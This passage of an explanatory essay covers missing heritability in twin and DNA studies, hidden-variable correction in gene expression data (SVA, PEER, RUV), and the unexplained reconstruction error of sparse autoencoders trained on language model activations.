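The narrow-sense heritability is 0.3. Even if researchers identified every variant and measured its additive effect perfectly, half of the estimated heritability would still seem to be missing. Zuk and colleagues called this surplus "phantom heritability". They calculated that if Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, depended on the slowest of three biological processes, interactions could account for 80% of the heritability then missing for the disease.

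Twin data may not reveal this. In the example, the equations imply that C is −0.1, which is impossible and should make a researcher suspicious. But if a shared upbringing adds 0.1 to both correlations, they become 0.6 and 0.3. A purely additive trait with a heritability of 0.6 and no effect of upbringing would produce the same correlations.

Evidence from real traits suggests that interactions usually have small effects. Heritability estimates from sibling regression include some interaction effects and those from RDR mostly do not, yet both average about 30%. According to Gusev, a purely additive model also fitted the similarity of relatives well for most traits in the sequencing study. Neither test is decisive, because the two within-family methods covered different traits, and interactions among many genes could affect identical twins while being almost undetectable in other relatives.

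### The environment that twins share

The twin formula also assumes that identical twins do not have more similar environments than fraternal twins. If parents, teachers and friends treat identical twins more alike, their correlation can rise for reasons other than the effect of genes on the trait. Every 0.1 that this adds to the correlation adds 0.2 to the estimated heritability.

A recent example is *Genes may explain about a third of earnings differences* (Dolan, 2026), which reports on 44,500 pairs of American twins. Twins of the same sex often work for the same company, which could make their pay more similar and inflate the heritability estimate. A comparison of identical pairs with all fraternal pairs would be especially vulnerable to this bias, because identical twins are always the same sex and about half of fraternal pairs are not.

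Researchers can test the assumption by adding other relatives to the model. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* describes how Robert Cloninger and colleagues did this for American IQ scores in 1979. From twins alone, they estimated a heritability of 0.56. They then added parents, adopted children and spouses, and allowed parents to pass on culture as well as genes. The heritability estimate fell to 0.33, and cultural transmission accounted for another 0.27 of the variance. Given the data from the other relatives, the identical twins were too alike to explain unless they also had a more similar environment.

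These larger models also need assumptions, and the results depend on them. Assortative mating makes fraternal twins genetically more alike, which should lower the twin estimate. In a German study of education, allowing for it raised the heritability estimate from 34% to 51% assuming people choose partners for their education, but only to 36% assuming they choose partners from a similar social background. In Norway, a model in which partners mostly resembled each other in background reduced the estimate from 50% to 44%, and including the twins' children reduced it to about 40%.

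Explanations of this kind work best for education, income and IQ. People don't choose partners by white blood cell count, and parents don't teach it to their children. Yet twin studies give higher estimates for traits like this too. Astral Codex Ten considers this the strongest evidence that both sides are missing something.

### Ultra-rare variants

The main remaining genetic explanation for the gap is variants rarer than one in 10,000, many of which occur in only one family. Relatives share these variants, so they would contribute to pedigree estimates, but the main sequencing analysis excluded them.

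Wainschtein and colleagues added 760 million of these variants. For most traits the estimates changed by only about 6%, in either direction. The exception was number of children, where the estimate rose from 0.074 to 0.126 and no longer differed significantly from the pedigree estimate. They advise caution because the analysis also gave significantly negative heritabilities for many traits. A share of variance cannot be negative, so the model must be wrong for variants this rare. Hawkes and colleagues also found that ultra-rare variants contribute little to height, BMI and body shape. Of the rare variants they confirmed for height, 97% lay near common variants already linked to it.

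Theory suggests that rare variants should contribute only a small share of heritability. Variants stay rare mainly when natural selection removes them, and selection acts most strongly on variants with large effects. The essay *Is missing heritability actually missing?* uses published estimates of the strength of selection to calculate that variants with a frequency below 0.5% should account for between 9% and 25% of heritability. The observed share for variants below 1% is about 22%, which is compatible with this calculation. The essay also cites a 2026 study by H. Wang and colleagues, which estimates that ultra-rare variants contribute between 0% and 3.4%.

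Education fits the model less well. Rare variants supply 43% of its sequence heritability, which the essay attributes to confounding by family and region. That may be correct, since rare variants are often concentrated in particular places, but the model's prediction has still failed for one of the most disputed traits.

Another way to look for rare variants is to study people with extreme values of a trait. If someone is very short because of many small genetic effects, their siblings should also be short, though less so. If the cause is a single new mutation, their siblings should be close to average height. *Sibling similarity can reveal key insights into genetic architecture* turns this into a test that needs no DNA data. The test can detect rare variants with large effects among people at the extremes, even when those variants contribute little to the trait's variance in the whole population.

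### The defence of twin and family studies

The psychologist Jay Joseph argues in *It's Time to Abandon the Classical Twin Method* (2026) that researchers should reject the method as evidence for genetic influences on behaviour and psychiatric conditions.

Visscher, who worked on both the sequencing study and the sibling study, defends the wider field (*In Defence of Behavioral Genetics*, 2026). He complains that critics hold human behaviour to standards they apply to no other trait, which he calls "human trait exceptionalism". He points out that breeders have changed the behaviour of dogs and foxes by selection, which would be impossible without genetic variation in behaviour. He also cites evidence that variants linked to education are concentrated in genes active in certain types of brain cell that are also involved in schizophrenia.

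These are good arguments that heritability is not zero, but Turkheimer doesn't claim it is. The dispute is about its size, and a successful fox-breeding programme cannot show whether the heritability of human education is 10% or 50%. Visscher also values heritability as an upper limit on how well DNA can predict a trait. If that limit is set too high, geneticists will keep looking for variants that do not exist.

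Turkheimer's more basic objection is that heritability has no single true value. It depends on how much genes and environments vary in the people studied. Twin studies alone put the heritability of education at 34% in the German sample and 50% in the Norwegian one, and both could be right. This does not explain the whole gap, however, because the sequence and pedigree estimates for height came from the same database and still differ by 0.17.

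As with the muon, a gap between two estimates can come from an error in either one, and the source of the error may differ between traits. For height, most of the original gap came from the DNA estimates. As samples and methods improved, these rose from 5% to 71%, close to the 80% that twin studies had given all along. For education, the within-family results suggest that the twin estimates were much too high and that uncorrected DNA estimates were also too high. For white blood cell count, estimates from sequence data and pedigrees agree almost exactly, at 0.32, and nobody has explained why twin studies give a higher figure.

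## Gene expression: estimating hidden variables from residuals

Heritability studies usually examine one trait at a time. Gene expression researchers measure thousands of outcomes in every sample, so they can compare each gene's residuals with those of all the others to estimate a missing variable that nobody has measured or even thought of.

A gene's expression is how actively cells use it, and researchers gauge it from the amount of RNA the cells have copied from the gene. A typical study produces a table with a row for each of some 20,000 genes and a column for each sample. The researchers also record a few facts about each sample, such as the patient's disease, age and sex. But they often don't know the exact mix of cells in the tissue, the patient's ancestry or the batch of chemicals the laboratory used, and any of these can shift the measurements for thousands of genes at once.

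Randomisation protects against the resulting omitted-variable bias less than one might expect. Leek and Storey (2007) point out in *Capturing Heterogeneity in Gene Expression Studies by Surrogate Variable Analysis* that an experiment has only one random assignment, which all the genes share. If the treated group happens to contain more old patients, every gene that responds to age will seem to respond to the treatment. If the groups are balanced, age only adds scatter, which hides real effects.

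### Surrogate variable analysis

Suppose samples 1 and 2 are untreated and samples 3 and 4 are treated. Unknown to the investigator, the laboratory processed samples 1 and 3 on Monday and samples 2 and 4 on Tuesday. Each residual in this made-up table is a sample's value minus the average for its group, treated or untreated.

| Gene | Expression in samples 1–4 | Effect of treatment | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
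| A | 7, 9, 11, 13 | 4 | −1, 1, −1, 1 |
| B | 8, 12, 8, 12 | 0 | −2, 2, −2, 2 |
| C | 10, 8, 12, 10 | 2 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| D | 7, 7, 13, 13 | 6 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Every row of residuals is a multiple of (−1, 1, −1, 1), which encodes the processing day. One gene's residuals could easily be noise, but noise would not produce the same pattern in gene after gene.

Real tables contain noise and several hidden variables, so researchers separate the patterns by singular value decomposition. This rewrites the table of residuals as a sum:

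residual of gene i in sample j = aᵢhⱼ + bᵢkⱼ + …

The pattern h has one value for each sample, and aᵢ is its strength in gene i. The first pattern accounts for as much of the table's variance as any single pattern can, the second accounts for as much of the remaining variance as possible, and so on. In the example, the first pattern reproduces the whole table, with strengths of 1, 2, −1 and 0 in the four genes.

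Leek and Storey built surrogate variable analysis (SVA) on this decomposition.

1. Fit each gene's expression to the known variables and collect the residuals.
2. Decompose the table of residuals into patterns.
3. Keep only the patterns that are stronger than chance would produce.
4. For each of these, find the genes whose expression is associated with it.
5. Decompose the original expression data for those genes, and take the pattern that correlates best with the one from the residuals. This is the surrogate variable.
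6. Fit every gene again with the surrogate variables added, allowing each gene its own coefficients.

Step 3 needs a test because even pure noise has a strongest pattern. The researchers separately shuffle each gene's residuals among the samples, which preserves the gene's scatter but destroys any pattern it shares with other genes. They fit the known variables again, decompose the shuffled table and record the share of variance each pattern explains. After many shuffles, they keep a pattern from the real data if its share is larger than nearly all the shares from the shuffled data.

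Step 5 uses the original data again because the residuals contain only the part of a hidden variable that the known variables cannot reproduce, which is z − dx in the hand-worked example. Step 5 can recover the rest from the original data if enough genes respond to the hidden variable but not to the treatment, as gene B does.

Leek and Storey simulated 1,000 studies, each with 1,000 genes, 20 samples and one hidden variable. The shuffling test found exactly one pattern in 99.5% of the studies, and the surrogate variable had an average correlation of 0.95 with the true one. This correlation was still 0.94 when the hidden variable had a correlation of about 0.5 with the disease. These simulations suited the method, since about two thirds of the genes that the hidden variable affected did not respond to the disease.

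Leek and Storey also tested SVA on kidney samples from 133 patients, in a study of how gene expression changes with age. Some samples came from the outer part of the kidney and others from the inner part, a difference that strongly affects the expression of thousands of genes. They withheld this information from the analysis, and the strongest surrogate variable had a correlation of 0.86 with tissue type. Without any correction, 422 genes appeared to change with age. Adding the true tissue type to the model raised the number to 795, while adding the surrogate instead raised it to about 550 (the paper gives both 538 and 563). The surrogate produced only about a third of the increase, although 96% of the genes identified with it also appeared in the analysis with the true tissue type.

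### PEER and RUV

SVA requires researchers to name the variables they are studying, which is impractical when those are millions of DNA variants. Studies that look for variants affecting gene expression therefore mostly use PEER ("probabilistic estimation of expression residuals"). *A Bayesian Framework to Account for Complex Non-Genetic Factors in Gene Expression* (Stegle, Parts and colleagues, 2010) describes the method behind it. It is a form of factor analysis, which explains many measurements by a few unobserved variables, called factors, plus separate noise for each measurement. The user sets a maximum number of factors, and the model shrinks the effects of unneeded ones towards zero.

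In people of European ancestry, this correction increased the number of genes whose expression was detectably associated with a nearby variant from 382 to 1,051. The added associations could have been false, so Stegle and colleagues looked for the same associations in other populations. The larger set recurred about as often as the associations found without correction. The additional variants also clustered around the starts of their genes, as the original ones had.

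RUV, short for "remove unwanted variation", uses controls, such as genes that the treatment cannot affect. Any pattern these genes share must come from something else. Risso, Ngai and colleagues adapted the method to RNA sequencing data and proposed three versions in *Normalization of RNA-seq data using factor analysis of control genes or samples* (2014).

| Method | Where it looks for hidden variables | If the hidden variable coincides with the treatment |
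|---|---|---|
| SVA | Residuals, then the original data for the genes involved | Fails |
| PEER | The whole expression table, with or without known variables | May remove the treatment effect |
| RUVg | Control genes | Can work if the controls are reliable |
| RUVs | Differences between replicate samples | Fails |
| RUVr | Residuals of all genes | Fails |

Reliable controls are hard to find. Laboratories can add known amounts of synthetic RNA to every sample, which the treatment should not affect. But in a zebrafish experiment, Risso and colleagues found that the synthetic RNA made up a consistently larger share of the readings in treated samples than in untreated ones. They got better results by using a larger set of the fish's own genes that had shown little response to treatment in a first analysis. However, the hidden variable could have biased that analysis and led to a poor choice of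 controls.

Others choose controls by trial. In *Removing unwanted variation from large-scale RNA sequencing data with PRPS* (2022), the researchers accept a set of control genes if it improves the corrected data, as judged by statistical measures and prior biological knowledge. This is practical, but it could count against a surprising but true result.

### A test with a known hidden variable

A good correction can increase or reduce the number of findings, so that number does not show whether the correction worked. When Leek and Storey compared two genetic types of breast tumour, SVA reduced the number of genes found to differ between them from 96 to 52. Many of the strongest differences had come from an unexplained subgroup within one type.

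Łabaj and Kreil (2016), in *Sensitivity, specificity, and reproducibility of RNA-Seq differential expression calls*, used a better test. Six laboratories had sequenced the same two reference samples, A and C, where C was three parts A and one part brain RNA. Any difference in expression reported between one laboratory's sample A and another's had to be a false positive. Every software combination they tried reported more than 2,000 such differences, and some reported more than 10,000.

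Dividing the number of differences between identical samples by the number of differences between A and C gives an estimate of the share of findings that are false. This estimate was 30–50% before correction. Correcting with a version of SVA for sequencing data typically brought it below 10%, although in a few cases it still reached 50%. Discarding genes with small differences or low expression brought it below 5%, but left only about a third of the genes.

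The conditions were favourable, because every laboratory had sequenced both samples. The hidden variable, the laboratory, was therefore unrelated to the difference under study.

### When the hidden variable coincides with the treatment

If the laboratory in the made-up example had processed both untreated samples on Monday and both treated ones on Tuesday, z would again equal x. Gene B's expression values would be 8, 8, 12 and 12. The treatment would seem to raise its expression by 4, and all its residuals would be zero, so SVA would have nothing to decompose.

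If the treatment and the hidden patterns overlap only partly, the order of the calculation matters. Some researchers subtract the hidden patterns from the expression data and then test the corrected data for the effect of treatment. Risso and colleagues warn that this can remove part of that effect. Fitting the treatment and the hidden patterns together avoids the problem because it adjusts both the expression data and the treatment for the hidden patterns, just as an added-variable plot removes x from both y and z.

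The best protection is to mix treated and untreated samples within each batch. *How data analysis affects power, reproducibility and biological insight of RNA-seq studies* (2015) calls proper randomisation essential for RUVs when researchers have no control genes and use every gene as a control. Risso and colleagues also recommend preparing several sequencing libraries from the same sample, because RUVs can correct only for differences that appear among replicates.

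### When the pattern is real biology

Some genes regulate hundreds of others. A variant in such a gene shifts the expression of all of them together, which looks the same in a table of residuals as the effect of a bad batch of chemicals.

Leek and Storey used this resemblance to demonstrate SVA. In 112 yeast strains bred from the same two parents, a few places in the genome each affected the expression of hundreds or thousands of genes. SVA found 14 surrogate variables from the expression data alone, and adding them to the model removed most of these widespread effects. The number of genes linked to a nearby variant then rose from 1,604 to 1,894. The adjustment therefore helps researchers find local effects, but it would hide master regulators from anyone looking for them.

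The widespread effects might be false if some technical disturbance happened to coincide with genetic differences among the yeast. We cannot tell from expression data whether this happened, but simulations with known regulators show that correction can remove real effects. When Stegle and colleagues ran such simulations, SVA and most competing methods removed the regulators' effects, while an analysis with no correction found nearly all of them. One version of their own method kept the effects by repeatedly estimating genetic effects and hidden factors together.

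Using the same number of hidden factors can help in one population and do harm in another. *Expression variation in connected recombinant populations of Arabidopsis thaliana highlights distinct transcriptome architectures* (2012) applied the method of Stegle and colleagues to crosses of a small flowering plant. Using ten hidden factors gave the most associations in one cross, but in another, using ten or fewer removed many of the links between genes and distant variants.

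Researchers can also keep hidden factors from absorbing a known variable's effects by fitting that variable first. *Tissue-specific impacts of aging and genetics on gene expression patterns in humans* (2022) found that some existing PEER factors correlated with the donors' age, so the researchers removed the effect of age from the data and estimated 15 new factors from the residuals. But this method allows omitted-variable bias. If older donors' tissue had been stored for longer, for example, some effects of storage would be counted as effects of age.

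### Simpler methods and single cells

*PCA outperforms popular hidden variable inference methods for molecular QTL mapping* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2022) questioned whether PEER was worth its complexity. It compared PEER with principal component analysis (PCA), which applies the same kind of decomposition directly to the expression table. In data from GTEx, a large American project on gene expression in human tissues, the PEER factors were almost identical to the principal components. PEER took up to 32 hours to run, while PCA took less than a minute. PCA also identified variants more accurately in simulations.

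Leek and Storey found that correcting with plain PCA could be worse than not correcting at all, because its patterns mixed the hidden variable with the disease under study. A disease can affect thousands of genes, enough to shape the main patterns in the expression table. A single DNA variant usually affects too few genes to do this, so PCA is less likely to cause the same problem in studies of DNA variants.

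Zhou and colleagues also criticised the usual practice of trying several numbers of factors and keeping the one that yields the most discoveries. For one part of the colon, GTEx had used 60 factors, but 12 gave nearly as many genes. They recommend using the shuffling test to set an upper limit on the number of factors. Recent papers still follow the older practice. *Multiomic QTL mapping reveals phenotypic complexity of GWAS loci and prioritizes putative causal variants* (2025) used up to 51 factors, the smallest number that gave the most discoveries, and *A catalog of transcriptome genetic regulation in a consanguineous Middle Eastern biobank* (2026) chose 45 in a similar way.

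Newer instruments measure expression in individual cells, so researchers can analyse each cell type separately and the mix of cell types in a tissue is no longer hidden. Batches remain a problem, and each cell type may need its own correction. In *Pitfalls and opportunities for applying latent variables in single-cell eQTL analyses* (2023), correcting for more factors increased the number of genes with a detected variant in one type of immune cell, up to about 30 factors. In another type, the number of genes peaked at 10 to 15 factors and then fell.

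Many single-cell studies add up the readings from all of a person's cells of one type to make a "pseudobulk" sample, which older methods can analyze. *Removal of unwanted variation in pseudobulk analysis of single-cell RNA sequencing data* (2025) adapts RUV to these samples, using pseudoreplicates in place of true repeated measurements so that the method also works for studies that have none. The pseudoreplicates must be biologically alike, or the correction will remove real differences between them.

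### A variable without a name

All these methods produce a list of numbers, one for each sample, with no indication of what the numbers represent. A pattern may not correspond to a single cause. If processing day and age both affect many genes, one pattern may combine the two and another may hold the difference between them. This doesn't matter for correcting the data, because removing both patterns removes the same variation as removing both causes. Zhou and colleagues suggest treating principal components simply as a summary of overall expression.

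To learn what a factor represents, researchers compare it with recorded facts about the samples. When Stegle and colleagues analysed yeast grown in two media, without giving the model the medium of each sample, the first factor closely matched the medium. In human data, one factor matched sex.

The match can be less clear. *Regulatory sites for splicing in human basal ganglia are enriched for disease-relevant information* (2020) estimated 13 factors from samples of deep brain tissue. Many correlated with RNA quality or batch, and nine correlated with brain region, although the model already included region as a known variable. The tenth of the 13 factors closely tracked the expression of *SLC6A3*, a gene expressed almost only in neurons that release dopamine, so it might measure how many of these neurons each sample contained. But these neurons are concentrated in one of the regions, so the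 factor might instead reflect some other difference between regions. Counting the neurons in each sample would be a way to find out.

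## What sparse autoencoders leave out of a language model's activations

Researchers can record everything inside a language model, but they still lack names for its variables, just as they do for the hidden variables that nobody recorded in a gene expression study. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes an activation for every token, a list of numbers that later layers use to predict what comes next. In Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, each list has 3,584 numbers, and most of them have no obvious meaning on their own.

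A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a language model's activations in terms that people can interpret. It rebuilds each activation approximately, and the part it fails to rebuild is a residual. Running the same text through the model again gives the same activation, so this residual contains practically no measurement noise. Its contents come from the model's computation or from the SAE.

### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

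An activation is a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A feature is a direction in that space that researchers take to stand for one concept, such as French text or the city of San Francisco. Their working assumption is that each activation is a sum of a few features, each multiplied by a strength.

Language models seem to represent more features than an activation has numbers, which researchers call superposition. The features' directions therefore can't all be at right angles to one another. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that measuring one feature therefore also picks up others that overlap with it. For example, a plane has only two directions at right angles, but it can hold three features at 120° to one another. If only the first is active, with a strength of 1, measuring along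 the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative values to zero recovers the right answer. If the first two are both active with a strength of 1, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both strengths come out at half their true size. Superposition works well only if few features are active at once.

An SAE relies on this sparsity. It has a dictionary of features, often tens of thousands or more, and works in two steps:

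strengths = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

Sae(x) = W_dec × strengths + b_dec

Here x is the activation, and W_enc and W_dec are matrices and b_enc and b_dec are vectors, all learned in training. The first step measures the activation along one direction for each feature, and the function σ then sets most of the results to zero. In a TopK SAE, σ keeps the k largest results, while in a JumpReLU SAE it keeps each result that exceeds its feature's threshold. The second step multiplies each active feature's direction, a column of W_dec, by the feature's strength and adds up the products.

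Training looks for the values that minimise

|x − Sae(x)|² + sparsity penalty

where |…|² is the sum of the squares of a list. The penalty grows with the number of active features or with their strengths. A TopK SAE can do without one because k already limits the number.

The reconstruction error is x − Sae(x). Researchers usually report its size over many tokens as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). An SAE with no limit on active features could copy every activation exactly without explaining any of them.

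### Two meanings of "dark matter"

In July 2024, Chris Olah of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in the company's *Circuits Updates* that SAEs were finding only a small part of what such models contain. His example was an SAE with 13 million features. Some of these represented neighbourhoods of San Francisco, but Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, so a full dictionary would need at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion.

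Most of these features would be active very rarely, and Olah thought that features rarer than some threshold might be impossible to find in practice. He compared an SAE to a telescope that shows the brightest stars first. He called the features an SAE could never show a kind of dark matter, in the original sense of matter that astronomers know only by its influence, as in the outer parts of galaxies.

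The estimate assumes that every coffee shop has its own feature. A model might instead represent a shop by combining features for coffee, a street and a name, which would allow a much smaller dictionary. Olah offered the argument as an informal idea and left open whether more efficient methods could find much rarer features.

Other researchers use "dark matter" for the variance that an SAE fails to reconstruct. Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet failed to reconstruct up to 35% of the variance, according to figures that Shi and colleagues collected.

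An SAE's fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) can differ greatly from the fraction of features it misses. A feature that adds s to the activation on a fraction p of tokens contributes p(1 − p)s² to the variance, much like the formula for a genetic variant. If p is one in a million, the contribution is about a millionth of s², so an SAE could miss thousands of such features with almost no effect on the FVU. Conversely, an SAE that has every feature but gets their strengths slightly wrong will still leave some variance unexplained.

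### Predicting the error from the activation

The second kind of dark matter is easier to study because researchers can compute it for every token. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024; journal version 2025) tested whether this dark matter has structure. The tests used the open models Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and more than 300 SAEs from the public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections.

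They ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through the models and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. That left about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions to 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest, so the regressions could not score well by memorising the data.

The first regression used the activation to predict the size of the error, measured as the sum of its squared components. It explained 70% to 95% of the variation. Simpler predictors, such as the token or the size of the activation, did much worse except in the first few layers.

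A linear formula can predict the error's sum of squares. Suppose an SAE lacks two features at right angles, which have strengths of 3 and 4 whenever they are active. The error's sum of squares is 9 if only the first is active, 16 if only the second is, and 25 if both are. Multiplying the first feature's strength by 3 and the second's by 4, then adding the results, gives the same three numbers. If the other features are nearly at right angles to these two, the formula also works on the whole activation. We would therefore expect the size of the error to be predictable if the error consisted largely of missing features.

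The second regression predicted the error itself, number by number. It explained between 15% and 72% of the variance, which Engels and colleagues summarise as about half. The share was lower for SAEs with larger dictionaries or more active features. This share is an unweighted average over the error's numbers, and Shi and colleagues warn that it may differ from the share of the total error explained.

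Some of this predictability follows from the arithmetic. The SAE is trained to reproduce the activation, so regressing its error on the activation is like plotting residuals against the observed outcome, which gives an upward slope whenever the fit is imperfect. If the error in one number of the activation is uncorrelated with the reconstruction, that number alone will predict a share of the error's variance equal to its FVU. With an FVU of 0.3, a result of 50% is more than the arithmetic requires, but it should be compared with 30% rather than zero.

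Engels and colleagues ruled out the trivial explanation that the regression had merely restored length missing from the reconstructions. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. If the regression had only corrected for this, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine of 1, but the cosine was about 0.5.

They also compared SAEs of different sizes for the same layer of Gemma 2 9B. A small and a large SAE mostly reconstructed the same tokens badly, though the large one's errors were somewhat smaller. Multiplying the small SAE's squared errors by a single constant predicted the large one's well.

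### Linear and nonlinear error

The second regression splits each error into a linear error, which is the part it predicts from the activation, and a nonlinear error, which is the rest. As dictionaries grew, the linear error shrank. The nonlinear error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers when the number of active features was held fixed, though it fell a little in some other layers.

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 features active at a time, Shi and colleagues give the fitted curve as

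FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317)

where n is the number of features in the dictionary. The formula gives 0.31 for 16,384 features and 0.22 for about a million. With a billion features, roughly Olah's estimate, 0.19 would remain. That last figure depends on the curve holding far beyond the sizes that anyone has measured.

To test whether the two parts differ, Engels and colleagues chose an SAE whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size and trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on linear error had an FVU of 0.54, and the one trained on nonlinear error had an FVU of 0.59. Features from the linear error also scored about 5 percentage points higher on interpretability, measured by how well a language model could use a description of a feature to predict where it would be active. Both results were better for the linear error, but the differences were small, and neither new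 SAE explained half the variance in its target.

In another experiment, which gave clearer results, the researchers searched for a better combination of the dictionary's existing features for each activation than the one the SAE produced. This cut the total FVU by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so poor combinations of existing features probably cause little of the nonlinear part.

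Their interpretation divides the error by its origin:

error = missing features + dense part + introduced error

The dense part is anything in the activation that is not a sum of a few features, such as noise. The introduced error arises when the SAE gives a feature in its dictionary the wrong strength or a slightly wrong direction. Engels and colleagues conjecture that the linear error is mostly missing features and the dense part, and that the nonlinear error is mostly introduced. Missing features and the dense part are in the activation, so a linear formula may be able to extract them. An SAE's thresholds make it a nonlinear function, so the errors it introduces should be harder to predict with a linear formula.

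They tested the idea on artificial activations made from an SAE's own reconstructions, whose features are all known. They added noise to these activations to imitate a dense part, and noise to the new reconstructions to imitate introduced error. The estimates from the linear and nonlinear parts correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90. But random noise cannot be predicted from the activation, so the test assumed the main point in advance. Real introduced error can be partly linear. For instance, an SAE that makes every strength 10% too small introduces an error nearly proportional to the activation. The test also failed on activations made from random directions.

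The measurements show that one part of the error is linearly predictable and shrinks as the dictionary grows, while the other part is mostly not linearly predictable and shrinks little. It is still a hypothesis that the SAE creates the second part.

### Training on narrower text

If SAEs miss features because those features are rare, training an SAE on text from one field should help by making that field's features common. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) starts from a finding much like Olah's. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them.

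SAEs trained for the Gemma 2 models on some 195,000 medical examples, mostly exam questions, explained about 15–20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained on much broader text. The medical SAEs had features for infectious mononucleosis and the sense of taste, while the Gemma Scope features for the same material included ones for the words "often" and "used". The medical SAEs' error was smaller and less linearly predictable. This fits the idea that the linearly predictable part of the error contains missing features, because the narrower training seems to have moved some of them into the dictionary.

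In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) applied Mill's method of residues almost literally. They kept an existing SAE unchanged and trained a second one on its reconstruction errors for text from a chosen field. The second SAE had only 1,024 features, with about five active at a time. The table shows the variance explained for Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model.

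| Text | First SAE alone | With the second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% |
| United Nations debates | 69.3% | 77.4% |

Adding a thousand new features removed half of the error on Russian text and hardly changed the results on general text. Russian is unlikely to be rare for the language model, but it was rare in the educational web pages the first SAE was trained on. So some missing features are rare only in the text that researchers happened to use.

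Training on the errors was not essential. The researchers also got 77.4% for the debates when they added 1,024 new features directly to the original SAE and trained only those. Some of the improvement may come from allowing five more active features, which would reduce the error even on familiar text.

### When one direction holds most of the variance

All these comparisons use variance explained, which can be badly misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trace the problem to certain tokens whose activations contain a few numbers enormously larger than the rest. These massive activations draw the model's attention to those tokens, and can be nearly the same whatever the text is about. Because variance depends on squared values, they can put up to 99.9% of it along one direction, the first principal component.

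Let w be the share of the activation variance along that direction. The squared error along the direction and the squared error outside it add up to the total, so

total FVU = w × (FVU along the direction) + (1 − w) × (FVU outside it)

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly. Error along it made up less than 0.3% of the total reconstruction error, so the first term is close to zero and

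FVU outside the direction ≈ total FVU ÷ (1 − w)

In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, w is 0.9685, so the factor is 1 ÷ 0.0315, or about 31.75. A total FVU of 0.443% therefore means that 14.1% of the remaining variance is unexplained, the same as the value Delisle and Tan measured directly. The table shows their results for five models.

| Model | Variance along the dominant direction | Total FVU | FVU outside the direction |
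|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.85% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.21% | 0.86% | 22.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.74% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.29% | 6.67% | 21.7% |

The total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 180 times lower for the Qwen SAEs than for the Gemma ones, but outside the dominant direction, the Qwen SAEs' error is 1.5 times as large. They explain 99.96% of the total variance, yet leave a third of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Equations for the level of money had a milder version of this problem.

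The problem's effect on a published SAE depends on how its makers prepared the activations. For Qwen Scope, a collection of SAEs, the FVU outside the dominant direction was typically 99 times the total FVU. The ratio fell to about 1.03 once Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8% of activations with extreme values. The typical ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, which Engels and colleagues used, so massive activations should have little effect on their results.

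### Why the most important features did not recur

Two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting weights learn partly different dictionaries of features. Even important features can fail to recur. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much worse GPT-2 predicted text when they removed each one from the reconstruction. Of the top 50, 47 had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

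This happens because an SAE can build the dominant direction in many ways. To rebuild an activation of 10 along that direction, it can use one feature that points the same way, with a strength of 10. It can also use two features that point 60° away from that direction on opposite sides, each with a strength of 10. Each then contributes 5 along the dominant direction, and their sideways parts of 8.7 cancel. The sideways parts can lie in any of hundreds of dimensions, so each training run can settle on a different pair. A TopK SAE limits how many features are active but not how strong they are, so it can use either solution without increasing its loss if k leaves room for both features.

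Removing one feature of the pair does great damage because the reconstruction loses 5 along the dominant direction and is left with an uncancelled sideways error of 8.7. The feature therefore ranks as very important, even though it may not represent any concept. To check this explanation, Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of each of the top 50 features. In four models, this did 88–100% as much damage as removing the features entirely.

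The correction is to subtract the dominant direction from the activations, train the SAE on the rest, and add the direction back to the reconstruction. In the models with the problem, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Error outside the direction fell by 34% in Qwen and by 1–5% in the other models. Even on ordinary tokens, about 27 of the 64 active features in the Qwen SAEs trained without the correction leaned towards the dominant direction, compared with one to three in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B.

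Researchers with an existing SAE can get a similar improvement in recurrence by ranking only the features that don't lean towards the dominant direction. A penalty on strengths works too, because the two tilted features need a total strength of 20, while one aligned feature needs 10. In GPT-2, such a penalty raised recurrence among the top 50 from 6% to 95% and barely changed the reconstruction.

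These corrections mainly improve the top of the ranking. Even with the dominant direction subtracted, only 44–68% of features across the whole dictionary recur. The corrected SAEs still miss 11–28% of the variance outside that direction.

### Explanations of the remaining error

Researchers have proposed several causes for the remaining error, and more than one may be right. The table lists what should reduce the error for each proposed cause. The entries in the last column depend on the conjecture about introduced error being correct.

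| Cause | What should reduce the error | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Rare features | A larger dictionary, or training on narrower text | Linear |
| Dense structure | More active features, or a separate component for dense signals | Mostly linear |
| Curved structure | More features along each curve, or features that work in groups | Either |
| Limits of fitting | A better training method | Mostly nonlinear |

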